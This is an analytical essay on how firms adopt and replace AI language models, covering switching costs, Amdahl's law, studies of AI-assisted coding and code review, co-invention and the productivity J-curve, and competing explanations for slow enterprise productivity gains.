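The value of g depends on the work, and is small for a firm that uses the model only to read invoices. At g = $2,000 the best interval between replacements is more than two years, but under its recent schedule Anthropic retires every model sooner than that, so the firm has to switch when its model is retired. Switching every 14 months would cost it about $8,000 a month more than switching at the best interval.

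The formula assumes that models improve smoothly and that every new model is better for the firm's work. A real release might be much better at contracts but no better at invoices, or it might make results worse. A firm could therefore run its own test questions on each release, which costs far less than migrating, and switch early when the gain is unusually large.

### Waiting for a better version

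A firm that has not yet adopted any model faces a similar decision. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in "On Technological Expectations" (1976) that buyers may sensibly put off a new technology if they expect a much better version soon, so fast progress can slow adoption.

Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman's 1984 paper "Technological Expectations and Adoption of Improved Technology" gives a mathematical model of when a firm should replace its technology. The firm pays a fixed cost to move to the best technology available, and does not know when the next improvement will come or how large it will be. It should switch once the gap between its own technology and the best one passes a threshold. Expecting faster progress can raise that threshold and delay the switch. If the improvements then fail to arrive, the firm may eventually buy a technology it had earlier passed over.

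This seems to contradict the square-root formula, in which faster improvement means a larger g and more frequent switching. But a firm has reason to switch when models have already improved, because the gap costs it money every month, and reason to wait when an improvement is due next month, because it can then pay for one switch instead of two.

Suppose the current model would save a firm $50,000 a month, a better one is due in two months, and the firm will keep whatever it installs until a year from now. Integration costs the same either way. Installing now gives 12 months of savings, or $600,000. Waiting gives only 10 months, so it is better only if the new model saves more than $60,000 a month, 20% more than the current one. The firm could also install the current model now and switch in two months, which beats waiting only if the switch costs less than the $100,000 saved in the meantime.

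A firm that always waits for the next release never starts, because another will be due two months later. It also misses the knowledge that people gain only by working with a technology, which Rosenberg himself later called "learning by using". Tursio's test questions and Verint's graded answers are examples, because both came out of earlier use and make the next switch cheaper. This learning may have limits, since the developers in Kim's repeat migrations learned to repair faster but not to prepare earlier.

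Expecting a better model may justify waiting to choose one, but it is a weak reason to postpone the data work, which is much the same whichever model the firm picks.

### Custom work that later models make redundant

Firms also have reason to be cautious about building too much around one model, because a later model can make that work unnecessary. This happened at Uber, where GPT-4 replaced invoice models that the company had trained itself. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in large firms.

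Some firms fine-tune a supplier's model by giving it extra training on their own examples. When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires every fine-tuned version. The company has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning since May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training there after 6 January 2027. A firm with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January and will have to find another method.

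Kim found that the median migration added six lines of code in applications that only send prompts, 63 in agents, 155 in systems that look up documents, and 693 in fine-tuned models. Only 62 migrations involved fine-tuning, and among the cases that people checked by hand, the heavier kinds of application were closer together, at 224 to 411 lines. These counts also exclude the work of collecting training examples, which probably takes more effort than the code changes.

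Suppliers drop tools as well as models, and firms can lose work as a result. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI was due to close Agent Builder, its service for storing reusable prompts, and its system for running customers' tests. A company that had built its tests there and was still using GPT-5 had to move the tests and replace the model within the same few weeks.

New functions can have the same effect. In November 2026 Google's API began to accept more types of Office file directly and to find the right tool in a large collection. Some customers had presumably written their own software for both. That software may still work, but they now pay to maintain something Google includes. Business rules, access rights and test questions usually outlast a change of model, so a firm that keeps them separate from its prompts has less to rebuild and a lower K at the next switch.

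## Redesigning work around the model

A firm can connect a model to its records, test it and replace it when a better one comes out without changing the order of its work or who approves it. In a poll of nearly 3,700 professionals reported in Deloitte's *Enterprise AI trends in 2026*, 48% said their organisation had introduced AI without redesigning the workflows or roles around it, and only 12% reported redesign at scale. These shares are rough, because the poll counted people rather than companies and Deloitte sells help with redesign.

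### Why a faster step may not speed up the whole

If one step takes a share f of the total time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a new software feature takes 100 days. Coding takes 30 of them, and deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and releasing it take the other 70. If AI makes coding five times faster, the 30 days shrink to six and the feature takes 76 days, so delivery is only 1.3 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit on the gain from speeding up one step Amdahl's law.

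| Coding's share of the time | Coding 2× faster | Coding 5× faster | Coding 10× faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 60% | 1.4× | 1.9× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 3.6× | 5.3× | 10× |

A better model saves little time once the step it speeds up is already fast. If the next release doubled coding speed again, the feature would take 73 days instead of 76. If the company kept its old model and halved the other 70 days, the feature would take 41.

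The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that speeding up one leaves the rest unchanged. Programmers who finish early could help with testing, which would shorten the 70 days. But they could also write more code, which would take longer to review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found such a gap. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. By the formula, if one step becomes 2.8 times faster and the whole process becomes 1.3 times faster, that step must have taken about 36% of the original time, which is close to the 30% in the example. The comparison is rough because 180% is the top of their range and a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains.

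### A company that doubled its pull requests

A study of a single company gives a better view of the steps after coding. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them into the main version of a program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting users or spending, and many of its programs were new, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

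The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used an AI tool and then kept rising with use.

To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. By this measure, AI had raised output about 1.5-fold by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and reached all developers at once, whether or not they used the tools. AI may have caused some of it, for instance through automated code review, so its full effect is between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold.

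The gains were very uneven. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while the lightest users gained nothing. Developers chose how much to use AI, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories the company had created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Many large firms run on much older software, so they would probably gain less.

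Anthropic released three strong models during the study, and AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of them. This is weak evidence that the releases made no difference, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last one, and a new model that helped everybody at once would not show up in the comparison. But the company's gains built up over months as people used the tools more, rather than arriving with the releases.

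The code still needed review. The company merged 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table applies the study's percentages to that growth, starting from 100 pull requests.

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
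| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month. People handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment, and AI reviewers or automatic approval covered the rest. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of the same size.

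The company therefore did redesign part of its work, since it could not have doubled its output with the old way of reviewing. It is hard to say whether the redesign was a good one. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem soon enough, and code that is merely hard to maintain can stay in place for years. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold, faster than those that added features (2.1-fold). The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

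The tools cost little compared with employing the people who used them. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. These figures exclude the other coding tool and the reviewers' time.

### Why the other steps change slowly

The person who uses a model usually has no control over the steps before and after. A purchasing clerk may use a model to draft an order in five minutes, but if the order then waits four days for three managers to sign it, the clerk cannot drop one of the signatures. Approval rights belong to other people, often in other departments, who gain nothing from giving them up and may be blamed if something goes wrong.

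Most organisations also limit what a model can do without a person. In Deloitte's poll, 69% of respondents said their organisation gave AI no autonomy or let it take only low-risk, reversible actions. Twelve per cent said AI could complete the work by itself while people audited the outcomes. Much of this caution is sensible because agents are still inconsistent, but if a person has to approve every result, the firm can use only as many results as that person has time to review.

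Roles and incentives tend to fit the old division of work. The software company's target counted merged pull requests per engineer, so an engineer who spent an afternoon checking a colleague's code added nothing to their count. AI had made writing code easier and reviewing it more important, but the target still rewarded writing. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well.

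The remaining obstacles are harder to count, and the best evidence on them comes from interviews. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) examines TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster with about 1,000 employees. TV 2 was several years into an agile transformation, replacing its traditional departments with small teams that make many of their own decisions. The study draws on interviews with 17 people between January and March 2026 and an internal survey that 260 employees answered in October 2025.

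Of the survey's respondents, 82% used AI at work and 38% used it daily. Daily use was 56% in one editorial department and 18% in another, a difference the researchers attribute to different kinds of content and work cultures. The second department had only 17 respondents, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Knowledge of where AI helped stayed with the people who discovered it. Teams could choose their own tools, and one interviewee described the culture as "anything goes". This made it easy to experiment, but few teams agreed on common methods, and what worked in one team rarely reached the others. One employee took a course and was impressed by an AI search tool, but then did not use it for months because daily work came first. Another said staff needed examples of what can go wrong more than further success stories.

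Some employees feared for their jobs. One recalled concluding with a colleague that "before long neither of us will have a job anymore". An employee who believes this has good reason not to show a manager how much of their work a model can do, so the fear may also help keep useful methods private. Journalists worried instead that their names would appear on text a machine had written.

These problems kept one software team from carrying out any of the several trial projects it had identified as worth doing. The team had written its own rules for using AI, but an enthusiast and a sceptic still disagreed about what was acceptable. After the team linked a fault in live software to AI-generated code, the sceptic began to scrutinise the enthusiast's work, and other developers became reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written. The enthusiast eventually stopped promoting AI.

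Moe and colleagues studied this team because people at TV 2 had pointed it out as an example of stalled adoption, so the case shows how a team can get stuck but not how often this happens. Broadcasters also worry more than most firms about credibility. Without a comparable company that lacked these obstacles, the study can't show how much delay each one caused. The researchers think AI mostly aggravated problems TV 2 already had, such as coordinating independent teams. If so, firms that were already bad at changing how they work will be slow to use AI.

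### Co-invention

Large organisations have been slow to adopt promising computer technology before. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) studied one such change in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*. They used the term co-invention for the work users do, after a supplier invents a technology, to find out by experiment how to make it valuable in their own organisation.

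Until the late 1980s, large organisations ran their accounts, payrolls and reservations on mainframes, big central computers that were reliable but hard to use and change. Client/server systems split the work between desktop PCs and shared machines called servers. Technologists expected a quick switch, because the new systems seemed to combine the power of a mainframe with the convenience of a PC. Mainframe makers soon lost sales and market value, but customers took much longer to switch.

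To find out why, Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 sites from 1989 to 1994, all of which had used a mainframe in 1989. These sites were close to 60% of all such users in the United States. The researchers compared several explanations, each predicting that a different kind of site would be slow.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The new system simply has larger benefits for some sites | Complex sites switch first, because they are unhappiest with mainframes |
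| Suppliers have locked their customers in | Sites that depend on a supplier's own software switch last |
| Computer departments obstruct change to protect their position | Sites with powerful computer departments switch last |
| Co-invention is expensive | Complex sites switch last, because they have the most to reinvent |

The evidence supported co-invention, and the two economists rejected the other three explanations. Organisations with complex or unusual programs faced the highest costs, and commercial software did little to reduce those costs. A company that had built an order system around its own rules could not buy a replacement with those rules already built in.

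The test was indirect because the data came from interviews with computer managers about the programs they ran. The researchers had to infer a computer department's power from signs such as the share of important programs it had written itself. That share could equally reflect how unusual the business was, so it is hard to separate obstruction from co-invention.

If language models follow the same pattern, the firms with the most to gain from them may be among the last to gain it. OpenAI's records would fit this pattern, since larger companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise more often but used it less per employee. But starting to use a language model is much easier, because a firm does not have to switch off a working system first, as a mainframe user did. The effort of co-invention comes later, when the firm wants the model to do a regular part of the work.

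Some of what a firm learns from one technology is useful for the next. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used American job advertisements to test whether firms that took up remote work during the pandemic later took up generative AI faster. Firms that could easily offer remote work might be better at technology in general, so he used only the remote hiring caused by outside pressure, such as competition for staff from employers that offered it. A rise of 10 percentage points in remote hiring in 2021–2022 increased the share of a firm's advertisements that mentioned generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 points.

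Schubert's explanation is that remote work made firms hire technical and managerial staff and invest in data systems and security, all of which generative AI also needs. His measure relies on job advertisements, so it misses much of the actual use. The effect is small in absolute terms, though few advertisements mentioned generative AI at all in those years.

### Finding uses and prescribing routines

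A firm can try to speed up co-invention by spreading knowledge of what works elsewhere. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning tested this with 515 fast-growing startups. All received AI model credits and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised production around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The two groups therefore had the same access and technical skills but differed in how much they knew about possible uses.

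The startups that received the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They sought 39.5% less outside capital and no more labour. The three researchers think a key bottleneck is the difficulty of discovering where AI creates value, which they call the "mapping problem".

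The revenue gains were largest among the top 10% of startups, so a typical one gained much less than the average suggests. Many also started with almost no revenue. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. For a large company that found an equally good use for AI, $40,000 would be a negligible increase in revenue.

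A startup's founders can read a case study and change how the company works the next day. According to MIT Sloan's *Get to know the 6 types of AI startups*, the management scholars Thomas Davenport and Jeffrey Shay think startups do not face the organisational and technical barriers that can stall AI projects in large companies. The experiment is good evidence that firms with identical tools overlook valuable uses, which is probably at least as true of a company with 100,000 employees in hundreds of departments. But because it studied startups, it provides no evidence that such a company could act on the same information in ten weeks.

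Large firms can also prescribe a new way of working, but this can go badly. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., who worked in pairs. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in its part of the company, with access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet by video call, talk the plan through, and then have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

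| | Worked as they liked | Followed the prescribed routine |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |

The experiment has serious weaknesses. The free pairs all worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. The researchers calculate that the time-of-day effect would have to be about three times as large as the biggest found in earlier research to explain all of it. A language model graded the plans and tended to favour longer ones, and adjusting for length reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3.

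Many pairs also never carried out the routine. Of the 62 that produced a plan and described how they had worked, 23 could not connect with each other and 17 met but used Copilot separately. The 22 that followed it scored 12.5 on average, still below the free pairs. Farach and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and the video-call software, so they had little to gain from this result.

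A single afternoon tests only the first attempt at a new routine. Pairs that had practised it for three months might have done better than the free pairs, or might have dropped it. Still, the instruction to work together with AI used up time that the other pairs spent on the plan, and a large firm that gave it to thousands of employees would lose that time across all of them before it learned whether the routine helped.

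### The productivity J-curve

Company accounts seldom record the time people spend on co-invention as an investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) showed how this distorts measured productivity. Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each produce $200,000 of output a year, or $20 million together. In the first year, ten of them stop handling claims and redesign the process around a model, so measured output falls to $18 million. Their redesign has value, perhaps $2 million, but the accounts record only the cost of their wages.

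In the third year everybody is handling claims again, and the new process lifts output to $23 million. Measured output per employee has fallen from $200,000 to $180,000 and then risen to $230,000, forming a J-shaped curve. The accounts exaggerate the fall because they left out what the ten employees were building. They also exaggerate the later 28% rise, since part of it is the return on that unrecorded investment.

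The effect on a whole economy can be large. The economists estimate that counting the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. The estimate covers earlier computer technology, not language models.

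Managers can also claim a J-curve before any gains appear. The insurer's measured output in the first year is $18 million whether its redesign eventually succeeds or fails. A manager who calls disappointing early results the bottom of the curve may be right, but a project that wastes money looks the same at that stage.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found a similar pattern in American factories, and argue that the early losses are real and not mainly an accounting effect. They used two Census Bureau surveys, covering 2017 and 2021, and records of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. The factories used older AI, such as systems that predict demand or spot defects in photographs. Erik Brynjolfsson co-wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent test of the first.

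Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. A rise of one standard deviation in the researchers' index of AI use went with a 1.33% fall in total factor productivity. A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI on plants that were on the margin of adopting it, gave a fall of about 44%. These estimates are so far apart that the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Plants that adopted AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests they were rearranging production.

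Early adopters that survived grew faster on average over the next four years. The same rise in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker at younger plants and, at firms of all ages, with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These later figures exclude firms that closed, so the average overstates what an adopter could have expected at the start.

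Older firms did worst. About half of their productivity loss was linked to dropping management practices that had worked well, such as the structured routines of "lean" production, in which a factory keeps little stock and workers deal with problems as they arise. A firm can therefore redesign too much as well as too little. For example, a firm that lets AI write and approve its code may lose the habit of having a second engineer understand each change.

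### What firms have gained so far

Few firms yet report a company-wide gain from AI. In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. The survey is a better guide than the consultancies' figures because its researchers do not sell AI projects and it asked about the whole firm. McKinsey's finding that 37% of respondents could attribute some operating profit to AI is consistent with this result, since a single successful project can add to profit without noticeably changing a large company's productivity.

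AI can save individuals a lot of time and still have little effect on the whole firm. Suppose 30% of a company's employees use AI, and each saves two hours in a 40-hour week. They save 5% of their own time but only 1.5% of the company's. That adds to output only if they fill the two hours with work the company needs, and if the colleagues who handle the next steps can keep up with the extra work. If the company's productivity already varies by several per cent a year for other reasons, an executive could easily report no effect.

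The evidence from company accounts is also mixed. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, among the largest listed American companies between 2016 and 2025, those that had adopted AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. This may be because the gains had not yet arrived, or because companies outside the technology sector with less productive staff find AI more attractive, which would hide a real benefit. OpenAI's study of public companies did find higher revenue per employee among heavier users, but neither study can separate the effect of AI from existing differences between the companies that use it more and those that use it less.

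Revenue per employee is also a crude measure for a company that has changed only one department. The software company in He and colleagues' study knew how many pull requests its developers had merged and roughly what the AI tools had cost. But the researchers had no measure of what the added code was worth to customers, so they could not say how much the company had gained from doubling its output.

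## Slow firms, immature tools or a normal pace: the rival explanations

Four years after ChatGPT appeared, most executives say that AI has not yet changed their firm's productivity. One explanation is that large organisations are slow to change. Others are that the tools are not good enough, that every major technology takes decades to pay off, and that AI is spreading very fast and the gains will soon follow. Which explanation is right matters because a slow firm should reorganise at once, whereas a firm waiting for dependable tools may be doing the right thing.

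### Slow organisations

The argument that slow firms are to blame rests on differences between customers who can all buy the same models. In its December 2025 report, OpenAI compared the top 5% of its enterprise customers with the median one. The top firms sent about twice as many messages per seat (a paid user account) and seven times as many messages to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a company sets up with its own instructions and documents. According to OpenAI, leading firms connect the model to company data, share methods that work, test results, have the backing of senior managers and plan how staff will change their work. But OpenAI does not report how many firms do these things, except for connecting the model to company data.

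Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said at an AI summit in India in February 2026 that any person can use a powerful AI system alone, but that an enterprise has many teams pursuing complex goals through many different systems, as reported by Marketing Edge, a Nigerian trade publication. For example, an employee can draft an email to a supplier with ChatGPT in a minute, but buying from that supplier may require purchasing, legal, security and finance staff to act in the right order, each in their own software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier blamed hesitation too. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* (2025) quotes him as saying that there is "always a reason to wait for the next model", and that the companies that learn fastest and keep the consequences of mistakes small will win.

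OpenAI's own documents weaken its claim that models and tools are no longer the main constraint. In the foreword to the December report, its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, expected the next phase to depend on "stronger performance on economically valuable tasks" and a better understanding of each organisation. Two months later the company released OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage agents. Powered by AI's *OpenAI COO says ‘we have not yet really seen AI penetrate enterprise business processes’* (2026) reports that the lack of adoption at scale helped to inspire the platform.

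### Immature tools

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote in June 2025 that the largest American companies had not transformed their work with language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because management is "too stodgy" (Patel, 2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his podcast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called slow diffusion an excuse that people use to gloss over missing capabilities (Patel, 2025).

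The ability Patel misses most in language models is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that anybody could train a model to do that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist has many other small tasks of the same kind. If training a model for one task cost $20,000 and the laboratory spent $5,000 a year on that task, it would need four years to recover the money. It would then have to train another model for the next task, whereas a new colleague would learn from a few corrections.

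Patel also compares adopting AI with hiring people. Companies hire all the time, although it is slow and they can't be sure whom they are getting. A model could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already worked well. He argues that if models could do what employees do, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people.

This is a good argument that models are not yet equivalent to employees. It doesn't show that firms already make full use of today's models, because a model could fall well short of an employee and still be useful for many more tasks than firms give it. Hiring is also easy partly because firms long ago set up the contracts, logins, insurance and supervision that employees need, and most have only begun to do this for agents.

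Patel backs his argument with the developers' revenue, which he puts at four orders of magnitude below what knowledge workers earn. The gap was probably closer to three orders of magnitude. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of roughly $30 billion at the end of 2025, a thousandth of the $30 trillion that knowledge workers earn. That gap is still very large, but slow adoption by firms would also produce a large gap.

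If Patel is right, a firm that limits its agents to short runs and has people approve the results is responding sensibly to the failure rates that researchers measure. The disagreement is then about how quickly those failures disappear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that nearly every weakness users notice goes away quickly, often within months, because developers collect tasks that show the weakness and train the next model on them. This method works for skills that many customers need, such as using a spreadsheet, but much less well for knowing how one laboratory stains its slides.

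### The pace of earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, expect AI to change the economy over decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and their adoption. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, so a faster supply of models directly speeds up only the first.

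Their strongest evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods are harder to check. The essay gives the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but a hospital needs the warning before that happens.

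Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption in ordinary office work to habits, the need to reorganise, and unwritten knowledge. Developers and customers have to learn by trying things, and for complex tasks each organisation may have to learn separately. Their essay also questions whether AI is spreading faster than personal computers did. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are evidence that early use was shallow, but they predate the agents of 2026 and are weaker evidence about use now.

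Electricity is their main historical parallel. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published in Faster, Please!, cites the economic historian Paul David in reporting that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) puts electricity's share of power in American manufacturing at just over 50% in 1919, about 37 years after Edison's station opened, and nearly 80% in 1929.

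According to David and Wright, factories were slow to electrify mainly because their owners had steam- or water-powered plants that still worked, and replacing them did not pay. Many owners added electric motors to the old arrangement, each turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. Later factories gave every machine its own motor, which let owners build lighter, single-storey factories, place machines in the order of the work, and stop one section without stopping the rest. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

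Redesign was only part of the cause. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914, as large power stations replaced small ones in factories. Real hourly wages in industry were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended, so saving labour became more valuable. Without these changes the delay might have been longer. Adopting a language model also does not require a new building, so the 37 years are a poor guide to how long AI will take. The episode is better evidence that firms can have sound financial reasons to keep an old system, and that adding a new technology to it may bring little benefit.

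### What historical adoption lags measure

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives 42 years for 25 technologies. The latest estimate, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, is 41 years for 31 technologies.

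| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Adoption lags have become much shorter, except for electric vehicles. The newest figures probably exaggerate the improvement. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag longer than 14 years, and any country that adopts later is missing from the average.

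A forecast for AI from these data depends on which trend one extends. For rich countries, Fink and colleagues estimate

ln(lag) = 3.673 − 0.00678 × (year of invention − 1820)

This gives about ten years for a technology invented in 2022. A separate estimate for technologies invented after 1990 is about one year, but it is based on only 12 observations.

The lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, so neither number measures how quickly firms put it to work. ChatGPT was available in most rich countries within weeks. The same study also measures how intensively a country uses a technology once it has it, which is closer to integration. Over a century of inventions, the lag fell by 67%, while intensity of use relative to rich countries rose by only 12%. Mobile networks were an exception, with poorer countries using 4G more intensively than rich ones. In general, new technologies now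 reach poorer countries much sooner, but the intensity of their use there has risen little relative to rich countries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar pattern within companies.

### Fast diffusion

Amodei thinks adoption is slower than progress in models but faster than that of any earlier technology. When Patel put the hiring argument to him in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt it many months sooner. At a large company, it has to pass legal, security and compliance checks, and leaders must justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain the decision to managers two levels below and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers.

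The example is a good reply to Patel because it holds the tool and the type of work constant. If the model's abilities were the only constraint, both developers would start at the same time. Amodei gave no data on the delay, but the dates from the banks that adopted GPT-4 are consistent with it. He also conceded part of Patel's case, saying that deployment was held back partly because agents still had to become more reliable at using a computer screen.

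His evidence for speed was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Anthropic probably took some of that growth from competitors. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of the enterprise market at 27% in 2026, down from about 50% in 2023. According to Marketing Edge, OpenAI's revenue rose from $6 billion to more than $20 billion in 2025, so the two companies' combined revenue grew a little over fourfold that year. That is still very fast, but the total includes individual subscribers, and a company's spending on AI shows only that it has bought the tool.

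Anthropic's spending plans also suggest that Amodei, who publicly predicts fast adoption, is unsure of its exact timing. He expected AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to two years, perhaps three. He thought they might take another one or two years, or at most five, to bring in trillions of dollars. Developers have to order computing power a year or two ahead, and he said that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion. It therefore ordered less than its growth rate implied.

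Agents might also shorten the delay by doing the integration. Amodei's example is an old program that checks software before release, which a company has to rewrite before it can use Claude Code fully. The model can rewrite it, but somebody has to notice the problem and ask. Faster data work would shorten the hypothetical insurer's overlapping schedule by at most four weeks, because the project would still have to wait for the legal review. Agents would save more time if they also helped the lawyers, but they can't decide which of two departments has the correct list of claims.

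### Whether new firms will replace slow ones

Amodei expects that if large companies stay slow, start-ups will either act as "glue" that makes adoption easier for them or take their customers. The second outcome would leave fewer large enterprises and more companies with very few staff.

Some evidence supports this. A new company has no old system to replace, which is what held back the factory owners. The start-ups in the experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning raised their revenue without seeking more labour, and older factories did worst with earlier forms of AI.

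But new firms need time to grow. Suppose one enters a market worth $50 billion a year with revenue of $10 million, and needs $5 billion to hold a tenth of the market. It would get there in about nine years if its revenue doubled every year, nearly six if it tripled, and less than three if it grew tenfold, as Anthropic's has, but hardly any company grows that fast. A new bank or insurer also needs a licence, capital and customers' trust, and it lacks the records that help a model answer questions about existing customers.

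Amodei's argument is hard to refute because he predicts fast change whether large companies adopt AI or lose to companies that do. Comparing industries would be a fairer test. If he is right, established companies should lose market share first where entry is easy, as in software, and much later where licences keep new firms out, as in insurance. If their share falls no faster in software than in insurance, the threat from AI-native firms is weaker than he thinks.

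### Testing the explanations

Each explanation has consequences that one can compare with the evidence.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Slow organisations | Firms with the same models use them to very different extents, and use keeps growing even for old capabilities |
| Immature tools | Work that is easy to check moves first, and use jumps at all firms together when tools improve |
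| Normal pace | Access spreads quickly, but deep use and productivity gains take decades |
| Fast diffusion | Deep use and spending multiply each year, and new firms take business from slow ones |

OpenAI's heaviest-using customers produce several times as many tokens per active user as typical ones. They also send twice as many messages per seat, a measure that agents' long outputs don't inflate. If these gaps came only from individual habits, they would nearly average out across thousands of employees, so something about the firms themselves must vary.

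The gap between companies could come from management, as OpenAI believes, or from the kind of work they do. If agents were dependable only for code, a company with many programmers would use them more. The gap exists in every industry that OpenAI reports, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, but two manufacturers can employ very different numbers of programmers. Wide gaps are therefore consistent with both slow organisations and immature tools.

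Software departments moved first, as one would expect if the tools were immature. OpenAI gave this explanation in August 2026, saying that code gives an agent clear context and tests make its work easier to verify, while many other office tasks are hard to specify and have no clear standard for a correct result. This is hard to reconcile with its statement eight months earlier that models were no longer a main constraint. But software departments also have other advantages. Programmers often choose their own tools, and, as Patel pointed out to Amodei, a codebase records much of what a new colleague would need to learn.

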